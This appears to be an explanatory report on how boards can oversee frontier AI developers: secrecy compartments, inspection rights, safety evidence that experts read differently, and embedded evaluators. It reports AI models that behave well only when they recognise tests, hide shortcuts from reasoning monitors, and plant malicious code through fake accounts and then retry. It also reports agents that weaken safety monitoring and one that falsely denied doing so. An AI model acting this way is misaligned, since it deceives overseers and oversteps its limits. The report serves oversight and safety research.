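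Restricting a method to a list of named people lowers the risk of a leak because each extra person adds to that risk. If each person who knows a method has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one of 20 people leaks it is 9.5%. Adding four outside directors raises the chance to 11.3%, or to 13.1% if directors are twice as likely to leak because they travel a lot and use their own devices.

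### OpenAI's project lists

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the changes sped up after January, when DeepSeek released a model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output.

Under a practice called "information tenting", OpenAI employees could work only on projects they were specifically cleared for. While the company was developing its o1 model under the codename Strawberry, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder. The company kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that tenting isolated even senior staff from one another and slowed their work together.

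Some employees found the rules almost unworkable. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI later refined the system but kept the principle, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*.

All four accounts draw on the same report, which relied on unnamed sources, and none explains how the lists treated directors. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said they had tightened security around their most capable models, but did not say whether fewer employees could now discuss those models.

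### What compartments cost a director

A developer usually gives access to a project's information only to people who need it for their work. Outside directors do no research, so they don't get access unless someone makes an exception. A director without access may not know that the project exists, and so cannot ask for access.

Once directors join the list of people allowed to see restricted research, each paper takes more effort to read. At RAND's fifth security level, people may handle the most sensitive methods only at secure company sites. A director who lives in another city could not receive such a paper by email a week before the meeting, and might have to travel for a day to read it for an hour.

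Compartments also leave fewer people who can connect what different teams know. Suppose one team finds that a model hides its mistakes, while another plans to let the same model check the company's security software. Anyone who knew both facts would object. But if the teams are in different compartments and each researcher belongs to only one, nobody has access to both. Even if 200 researchers are spread evenly over ten compartments and each belongs to two, an average of only four or five people belong to any given pair.

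In that case only senior executives may know both facts, so the board depends even more on the managers it oversees. A director also learns less from a private conversation with an employee. Staff surveys like those Anthropic used for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 are less informative too, if each respondent has seen only part of the evidence.

Security rules can also leave a director with less to read. Staff may settle a sensitive matter in conversation instead of writing it down. At RAND's third security level, companies keep paper copies to a minimum. At the fourth, working copies of sensitive data expire, and companies may give people slightly different versions of a document, a technique known as a canary trap, to trace leaks. A director who compared two such versions could mistake a planted difference for a contradiction.

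On the other hand, a company that enforces its access lists has to record who opened which files. A director can use these logs to check whether the people who approved a safety decision had opened the test results first.

Directors who cannot follow a paper may be unable to get help with it. A consultant must also be on the access list, and RAND's fifth security level would admit only people with clearance from a single country, which excludes many foreign specialists. Even outsiders with access may be unable to share everything they learn. METR's published assessment, for example, contains redactions. Directors may legally rely on a qualified expert, but this helps little if the expert could not see the tests.

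### The right to inspect records

A company's security policy does not override a director's legal right to inspect its books and records. Delaware courts call this access "virtually unfettered" when the director has a proper purpose, according to Troutman's *Court of Chancery Reaffirms Directors' Broad Books-And-Records Inspection Rights* (2019). If the company refuses, it must prove that the director's purpose is improper.

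John Schnatter, the founder of the pizza chain Papa John's, tested a director's right to information after he resigned as chairman in July 2018 over a racial slur on a conference call. He was still a director and asked for records of how the rest of the board had handled the matter. In January 2019 the Court of Chancery ordered the company to hand over many of them, including relevant messages on personal accounts. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the court also held that a director should generally have at least as much access to information as the other directors.

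Altman and Amodei both sit on their companies' boards, so another director could use this principle to ask for what they know. The company might answer that they learned it as chief executives, not as directors.

Courts can limit a director's access to company records. In *Bizzari v. Suburban Waste Services* (2016), the court restricted a director who wanted to use the records to compete with the company or harm it. Morris James' *Court of Chancery Denies Director Full Inspection Rights* calls the decision "almost unprecedented". In *Chammas v. NavLink* (2016), the court distinguished records that directors may inspect from those they may not. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* advises directors to ask for what they need and not for "all communications", which might include routine daily exchanges. A court can also attach conditions to an inspection,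 such as keeping the records confidential.

Such cases are rare, so it is unclear how a judge would treat a director who wanted to read a secret training method. The director's right to see records of who approved a model's release would probably be stronger than the right to see the method, because a director can more easily explain why overseeing the company requires those records.

A director's right to inspect company records covers only what someone recorded, and enforcing it can be slow. Schnatter's lawsuit took nearly six months, long enough for a leading AI developer to release two new flagship models. Few directors would sue their own company over a single test result, but managers who know that a director could win have a reason to hand the result over.

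Some overseers cannot make full use of directors' inspection rights. Kolter sits only on the board of OpenAI's foundation, so he depends mainly on the powers in the agreement with California. Anthropic's trustees are not directors either, and although their trust owns a share, stockholders have narrower inspection rights than directors. A Delaware court also cannot order a company to show federally classified information to a director who lacks clearance.

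### The cryptographic findings of 2026

Developers used to publish what their models discovered about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. The attacks did not affect any system in use.

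In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them, and would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries.

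*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the private talks between the developers and the government back to the summer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, was alarmed, and the administration asked the companies to pause. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all done so, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said Anthropic paused in October.

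It is unclear what the companies' directors knew. Neither the joint statement nor VandeHei's article mentions a board, and the statement does not identify who may still see the findings. Outside directors could have access to them, could have heard a summary, or could have learned of the matter from the news.

Anthropic's directors had a particular reason to want to know about the pause, because the company sold shares to the public in November. American law can make directors liable to investors if the registration document for a share sale omits something important. The pause may not have been important enough to disclose, but a director would have needed to know about it to judge that.

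Some of OpenAI's overseers would need less help than most in understanding the research. Christiano has a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the NSA until 2024, joined OpenAI's board that year. They might find it harder to get access to the findings than to understand them.

The government may soon decide who is allowed to know about some AI research. The NSA is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and to show the agency significant findings first. It is not known whether these would be formal rules or how widely they would apply. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when." One of Reuters' sources said some cryptographers from other countries might lose access to their own work. A director without a clearance could similarly be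 barred from hearing about research they are legally responsible for overseeing.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, a board might learn that a launch is late without learning why, and would struggle to judge whether managers had mishandled the model or done what the government asked.

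### Defense contractors' cleared committees

Defense contractors have long had directors who are not allowed to know what the company is building. Federal rules require a contractor's most senior manager to hold a security clearance, and let the company formally bar directors who lack a clearance from access to classified information.

Lockheed Martin's *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter* (2026) requires at least three independent directors with appropriate clearances to oversee the company's classified work. They review the finances and risks of classified programs, the company's defenses against spies and disloyal employees, and the results of government inspections and other outside audits. At least one of them also sits on the audit committee. They meet at least twice a year, partly without managers, and can hire advisers at the company's expense.

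The committee's four members are Heather Wilson, a former secretary of the Air Force; John Aquilino, a retired admiral; John Donovan, a former AT&T executive; and Patricia Yarrington, a former finance chief of Chevron. Wilson and Aquilino have worked with secret programs in government, while Donovan and Yarrington are more like the outside directors AI developers usually appoint.

The committee reports its actions to the full board at the next meeting, but only as far as classification rules allow. The board can reverse most of those actions, but directors may not be able to hear the reasons for them, so in practice they have to trust the committee.

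Even the committee does not see everything, because some programs have restrictions beyond an ordinary clearance. The company asks the government for access to these programs when the committee needs it, and members do not have to maintain that access continuously.

The arrangement does not prevent expensive mistakes. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin reported a $950 million loss on an unnamed classified program in its aircraft business. Investors could see the cost but not what had gone wrong. Outsiders do not know when the committee learned of the trouble, so they cannot tell whether it failed or kept the loss from being larger.

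An AI developer could set up a similar committee without government help, as long as the secrets are its own. Members could agree to the same confidentiality and security rules as staff and read papers on company premises. They would have to meet more than twice a year because models change quickly. The other directors could at least hear whether the committee received everything it asked for and whether any member disagreed. Classified findings would require directors with security clearances, which often take months to obtain, so a board that waits until it needs a cleared director will probably be too late.

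Cubic, a smaller defense company, allowed executives to fill up to a third of the seats on its committee for classified work, though an independent director had to chair it. At an AI developer, this would save time on explanations, but managers would sit on a committee that is supposed to question what they say.

### Evidence that a secret is safe

Directors usually need evidence that the company protects its secrets, rather than the secrets themselves. For a model's weights, this evidence includes the number of people who can access them, the log of who has, and the results of attempts to break in. Reading the weights would show a director only billions of numbers, and each additional copy is another one that could be stolen.

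Suppose the board pays a security firm to try to steal the weights, and all ten of its attempts fail. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, ten failures in a row would still happen about 11% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from proof. The strength of the evidence also depends on the firm's skill. Ten failures by people who work like a criminal gang are weak evidence of security at RAND's fourth and fifth levels, where the attackers are states. A director doesn't need to know how the firm tried to get in to ask which level of attacker it could imitate.

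A board can learn that a secret project exists without learning its contents. At RAND's third security level, a company already keeps a register of its compartments and the people in each. Directors could ask for a version that lists only each compartment's codeword, number of people, responsible senior manager and date of last safety review. A director who noticed that one compartment had grown from 10 people to 80 without a review could ask why.

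The size of a list also helps a director judge whether security is the real reason for a refusal. In the earlier example, adding four directors to a list of 20 raised the chance of a leak from 9.5% to 11.3%. With 300 people on the list, the chance is about 78%, and four more add less than half a percentage point. A manager can reasonably want to keep directors off the list of 20, but would need a reason other than the risk of a leak to keep them off the list of 300.

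Evidence is harder to separate from the secret when the question is whether a model is safe. A director who wants to know whether a new training method teaches a model to hide its mistakes may need to know how the method works, or to rely on someone who does. The cryptographic findings are an intermediate case. Directors do not need the mathematics to decide how tightly to guard the model that found the weaknesses, or whether to sell access to it. But they need to know what the model can do, and the government may want to keep exactly those details secret, such as which systems the model can attack and how much computing power it needs.

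## Safety evidence that experts read differently

Even a director who gets past the security rules and reads everything the company has on a model may find that the evidence supports more than one conclusion. METR's evaluators were in a similar position in October 2026, when Anthropic showed them a large amount of unpublished data on how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure what to make of it.

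### One passed test, two conclusions

Two experts each give a model a 10% chance of being unsafe. The model then passes a test that safe models always pass. They disagree only about how often an unsafe model would also pass. One thinks an unsafe model would recognize the test half the time and behave well until it was over, while the other thinks this would happen one time in twenty.

If 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and all 900 safe ones pass a safety test, the share of passing models that are unsafe depends on how many unsafe models also pass. An expert who thinks half of them would pass will estimate that 50 of the 950 passing models are unsafe, or about 5%. An expert who thinks only one in twenty would pass will estimate 5 of 905, or about 0.6%. Both reason correctly from the same result, but they make different assumptions about how often the test misses unsafe models.

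With the costs in the earlier release example, 100 for a defect and 20 for stopping, both experts would approve the release. But if a defect would cost 1,000, the board should stop the release when the probability of a defect is above 2%, and one expert would vote to stop while the other would vote to approve. The test's documentation can't resolve their disagreement, because it records what this model did, and they disagree about what an unsafe model would have done.

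More tests may not help either. If an unsafe model recognizes half of all tests at random, five passes in a row lower the more worried expert's estimate to about 0.3%. But if half of unsafe models recognize every test and the other half recognize none, the first test catches every unsafe model that testing can catch, and the estimate is still 5% after five passes.

A director who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right would put the risk at about 3% and stop the release, for a loss of 20. Learning which expert was right would let the director approve the release about half the time, cutting the average loss to about 13. Finding out how often unsafe models recognize this test would therefore be worth up to 7, while repeating the test might be worth nothing.

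### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study and 50% for guessing. The models in that study are now several generations old.

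A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behavior. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers manipulated this belief, the model acted covertly less often if it thought it was being tested and more often if it did not. They could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

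Anthropic tried a more direct method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same year. Its researchers found patterns of activity inside the model associated with recognizing that a scenario was artificial, and suppressed them. The model then behaved worse in some tests.

A few months later, evaluation awareness kept one outside test from producing much evidence. Apollo received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. According to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, meaning that the model did not flagrantly pursue aims its developer did not want. But the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. A board told only that Apollo had found no egregious misalignment would have been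 misled.

Hobbhahn told senators that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading (*On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, 2026). Hobbhahn runs Apollo, which sells testing for misalignment, but the Opus 4.6 episode supports the claim.

Evaluation awareness also makes a failed test harder to interpret, because a model may break rules when it thinks the test is a game. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, unsafe models fail half the time, and safe models fail 20% of the time for this reason. A failure then raises the chance that the model is unsafe to only about 22%. If safe models never failed, a failure would raise it to 100%. Managers who want to launch will prefer the explanation that the model thought it was playing a game.

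### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, for signs of cheating. Reading the reasoning is one of the few ways to find out why a model behaved well, and it is how Apollo learned of Opus 4.6's suspicions. But training can change the written reasoning without changing the model's behavior.

Google described such a case in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them, which someone reading the reasoning would have missed, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

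A director who saw only the 61% would have thought the model had improved, and so would a developer that made the same mistake without noticing. Google cited the episode as a reason it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI researchers had reported a similar effect in 2025. They deliberately penalized a model for writing about cheating, and it kept cheating but hid its intentions.

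Experts largely agree on this question because they could count the shortcuts with and without the penalty. Directors can use this finding by asking whether any part of training rewarded or penalized the model's reasoning. If it did, the fact that reviewers found no problems in the reasoning is weaker evidence of safety.

### Anthropic's August risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of its models up to July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. In February it had rated that risk very low, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported. Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support the older rating.

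Part of the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does would be very unlikely to go unnoticed. Anthropic gives four reasons. It judges that its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests of the new ones each make such a problem "unlikely". It also judges that its experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how it trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

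Whether those reasons justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose a director initially puts the risk at 10%, and each reason alone would halve the odds. Four independent reasons would lower the risk to about 0.7%. If one shared weakness could make all four wrong, they count as little more than one reason, and the risk is still about 5%. At least two of them share the weakness of evaluation awareness, since earlier models may also have behaved well because they recognized tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

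Three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the argument but not the data behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, though METR made small changes after Anthropic commented. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the method and affirmed that the risk was low.

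METR had reacted similarly before. In its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might weaken Anthropic's alignment tests. METR also accepted the conclusion Anthropic drew from its February staff survey, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

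A director who asks METR whether it agrees with Anthropic will be told that it does, but may not learn that its reasons differ. For Opus 4.6, METR relied partly on the model's months of public use. A board voting on a new model has no such record and must rely on the argument that METR found weak.

For a second review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and the unpublished data, but the disagreement remained. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR disclosed in a separate assessment of research speed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers outside the company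 therefore can't judge who was right, though Anthropic's directors could ask for the full version.

### Rival explanations of the 2026 incidents

Real misbehavior can be as hard to interpret as a test score. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside systems or otherwise exceeded their instructions. Developers had full transcripts of what the agents did, but the explanations still differed between companies and sometimes within one.

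The most closely studied case happened in July, during hacking tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models. Testers asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. When permitted methods failed, the model guessed that its target downloaded software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It opened a fake account there, submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and urged the developer by email to approve it. After an outsider warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to slip the code in again, but nobody approved it.

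AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and found actions outside the permitted scope in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both later found far less of this behavior in newer models. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, but AISI could not rule out that the newer models were careful only because they recognized a test.

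If training improved the model, it should behave as well with customers as it did in the test, but it might not if it only recognized the test. Repeating the same kind of test cannot show which explanation is right. Testers could instead suppress the model's signs of recognizing the test, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the good behavior lasted.

One possible excuse for Mythos 5 is that it thought the people it attacked were not real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated copies of the original task. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper found similar results in other companies' models, and recommended that testers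 treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

In four other incidents, Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests by an outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the model was told in these tests that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". A critic quoted by Mowshowitz says Anthropic later retreated from this position. Anthropic's September assessment judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything.

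Experts differ partly over what "alignment" means. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines it as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. By that definition, a reckless model is misaligned even if it has no goals of its own, so the letter's claim about goals could be true and still be too reassuring.

In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied having done so. According to ABC News, OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Persistence might explain why an agent disabled an obstacle to its task, but it explains the false denial less well, unless the agent had lost track of what it had done.

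Directors need to know which explanation managers believe, because the two problems need different fixes. If a faulty connection was the cause, engineers can fix it in a day. If the model disregards limits when a task is hard, it may do so wherever staff or customers use it, and the company may have to retrain it. Managers have a reason to prefer the explanation with the cheaper fix, though it could still be right. A director could ask them what they would expect to see over the next three months if they were mistaken.

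### A 15% forecast and its doubters

Disagreement about present models contributes to much larger disagreement about future ones. Christiano, of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which works out to about 6% in each of the second and third years. Christiano therefore expects the danger to grow.

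The argument is that once AI can do all AI research, better models would produce still better ones, and six months of this might bring more progress in methods than the past decade. It also holds that developers train agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to undermine human control and hide that they have done so. Christiano thinks the recent incidents show that this danger is no longer only theoretical, but calls the percentages subjective beliefs, not stable estimates from a model.

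Other researchers doubt the evidence for the second part. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and co-authors at AISI, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Some of the ape researchers reported that chimpanzees were forming sentences, but when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that Nim was largely copying his teachers. The paper argues that research on scheming has similar faults because it relied on striking anecdotes, described models in human terms and often had no clear theory of what scheming was. It calls for experiments with proper control conditions and does not claim that AI is safe.

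Both Christiano and Summerfield's group could therefore be right. The evidence that models schemed in 2025 could be weak, and much more capable models could still pose a substantial risk in 2028. The criticism also predates the 2026 incidents, and AISI's own investigation of Mythos 5 answers some of it, since the researchers varied the situation and compared several models instead of relying on one alarming transcript.

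Forecasters who study the same arguments may still disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had people who were worried about AI and people who were skeptical discuss their reasons over about eight weeks. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance that AI would end or permanently cripple humanity by 2100 at about 20%, while the typical skeptic put it at about 0.1%. Much of the difference came from general views about how quickly the world changes and how well societies adapt, which a briefing on a particular model is unlikely to change.

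Averaging estimates of 20% and 0.1% gives about 10%, which neither group believes. A director learns more by asking what each side expects to happen within the next year, because those forecasts can be checked while the director is still on the board.

### What drug companies settle before a trial

Anthropic's board includes the chief executive of Novartis, who must find this kind of disagreement strange. Before a large drug trial starts, the company specifies its main measure of success, such as the number of patients who have a heart attack within three years, along with how many patients it will enroll and how it will analyze the results. American companies can agree on these points with the Food and Drug Administration in advance. Experts may still argue over whether the drug is worth its side effects, but they know what result would have counted as failure.

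Choosing the main measure before seeing the data makes a large difference to the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of heart disease treatments and supplements that a US government institute had funded. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main measure publicly, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things may have changed too, but researchers who choose the measure after seeing the data can usually find one that looks good.

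Drug trials also have a remedy for a problem like evaluation awareness. Patients often feel better just because they know they are being treated, so researchers give some of them a dummy pill and tell neither patients nor doctors who got which. AI testers have no equally reliable method. They can make tests resemble ordinary use, but a more capable model may detect smaller differences.

Experts who agree on a measure can still disagree about the evidence. The biotechnology company Biogen ran two trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and stopped both in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. With more data, one trial met its main measure and the other did not. Ten of eleven outside advisers told the regulator that the successful trial was not enough evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was undecided. The regulator still approved the drug in 2021, based on a different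 measure.

AI developers set some thresholds in advance, but they also revise them. The August risk report updated Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. In a drug trial, changing a threshold after the data came in would look like cheating. It is easier to defend at an AI developer, because models become too capable for existing tests and an old threshold may no longer indicate danger. A board could still ask to see the latest results under both the old and new thresholds, and ask managers before each round of tests what result would make them delay the release.

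### Facts and acceptable risk

More data would narrow some of these disputes. Researchers can deliberately build unsafe models and test them to estimate how often such models pass. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could use the model only as a customer would, failed. If a test missed one unsafe model in four, the risk in the example of the two experts would fall from 10% to 2.7%. Four teams are too few for a firm number, and a model that became unsafe by accident might be harder to catch than one that researchers built to be unsafe.

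Other disputes that seem to be about evidence depend on what people mean by a word such as "aligned." In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025), an Anthropic researcher, considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but worried about future ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that models do sloppy work and oversell it, especially on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. A model can have decent values and still exaggerate how much it has finished, so a director should ask which behavior each expert has in mind.

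Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence. The claims are that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never attempted it during internal deployment, and that staff would detect any reasoning about it. Two experts who disagree about a model's overall safety may find that they accept the first three and differ only on the last, and the board can then pay for work on that one.

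No experiment can determine how much risk is acceptable. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), So8res points out that leaders of AI companies regularly acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, but say they can build them more safely than their competitors. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) charges that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control while racing to build it first. In a reply to such criticism that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei argues that a company at the frontier can push the whole industry toward better practices. Evidence could show whether rivals have copied Anthropic's safeguards, but people who agreed on that could still disagree about whether Anthropic's influence justifies the danger.

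The two experts' estimates can be set against different views of how much risk is too much:

| Estimated risk after the test | Director who stops above 0.2% | Director who stops above 2% | Director who stops above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Stop | Stop | Approve |
| About 0.6% | Stop | Approve | Approve |

Only the director in the middle needs to know which expert is right. The other two would vote the same way whatever they learned about evaluation awareness, so they should spend their time on something else. Directors who accept the same estimate but still disagree should debate the limit instead of asking for more tests.

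Other industries have written down limits on acceptable risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guideline is that a reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year. Across the country's roughly 94 reactors, this allows almost a 1% chance a year that at least one will suffer such damage. Christiano estimates a 4% chance of loss of control in the next year, which would be far worse than a damaged reactor. The safety frameworks at OpenAI and Anthropic set their thresholds mainly by what a model can do, so a director cannot tell from them what chance of catastrophe the company would accept.

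Technical experts have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable, so directors without technical training need not defer to them on that question. Directors do have to separate it from the estimate of the risk itself. An expert who calls a model "safe enough" is both estimating the risk and judging it acceptable, and a rating of "low" could mean 3% to one reader and 0.03% to another. A director can ask the expert for a numerical estimate of the risk, then ask separately how high that number would have to be before the expert would stop the release.

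## Outside evaluators who work inside the company

A director who wants an expert's estimate of a model's risk can ask an employee, who has seen the evidence but works for the company, or an outsider, who is independent but has usually seen little of it. A third option is an embedded evaluator, who works for an outside organization but spends weeks or months inside the company with access close to an employee's.

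### How an embedded assessment works

Before an assessment starts, the developer and the evaluators have to agree on its terms. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, describes the choices they face and recommends an option for each.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the requirements for outside evaluators, and rules out people who hold shares in the company they assess. GovAI recommends that evaluators examine at least how well the company monitors its own AI agents, what limits it puts on those agents, and whether its models behave as intended throughout their development.

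Evaluators may use internal systems, read documents and logs, and interview staff. Under GovAI's standard, they should see whatever an employee doing similar work could see, and anything else they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain. A visit can last a fixed time, run until the evaluators have finished, or continue indefinitely. GovAI prefers indefinite visits because models change so quickly.

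At the end, the evaluators write a report and show the developer a draft so that it can remove sensitive details. GovAI would not let a company cut a finding because it was unfavorable, and would have the evaluators tell readers whether the cuts affected the conclusions. A senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body. GovAI names OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as examples.

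Companies take some risk when they let outsiders in. In the earlier example of a secret that 20 people know, adding six evaluators would raise the chance of a leak within a year from 9.5% to 12.2%. Attackers can also target the evaluators' organization. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. GovAI suggests supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off the premises and requiring a waiting period in their contracts.

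### Short visits in 2026

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor its AI agents for misbehavior, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

Evaluators who work inside a company can still lack the access they need. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. According to GovAI, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material and so little time that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

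One employee from each organization also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its agents and found new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this when the findings came out in October.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators permanently, whatever its rivals did, and Altman later promised similar access at OpenAI. Anthropic also signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside evaluators.

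According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic announced the arrangement on October 15. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in sensitive categories that the terms define in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

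In its largest assessment, from August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, figures on computing power and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access unprecedented. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

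One simple record, the date when most employees could first use each model, turned out to be especially useful. With these dates, METR could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold. A board could get the same dates from the list of models described earlier.

Two and a half people working for eleven weeks on a single question comes to about 1,100 hours, not counting the time Anthropic staff spent helping them. An outside director who spent two hours a month on the company's models would need more than 45 years to match that, and would start without METR's expertise.

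### What METR concluded

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can check. The team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

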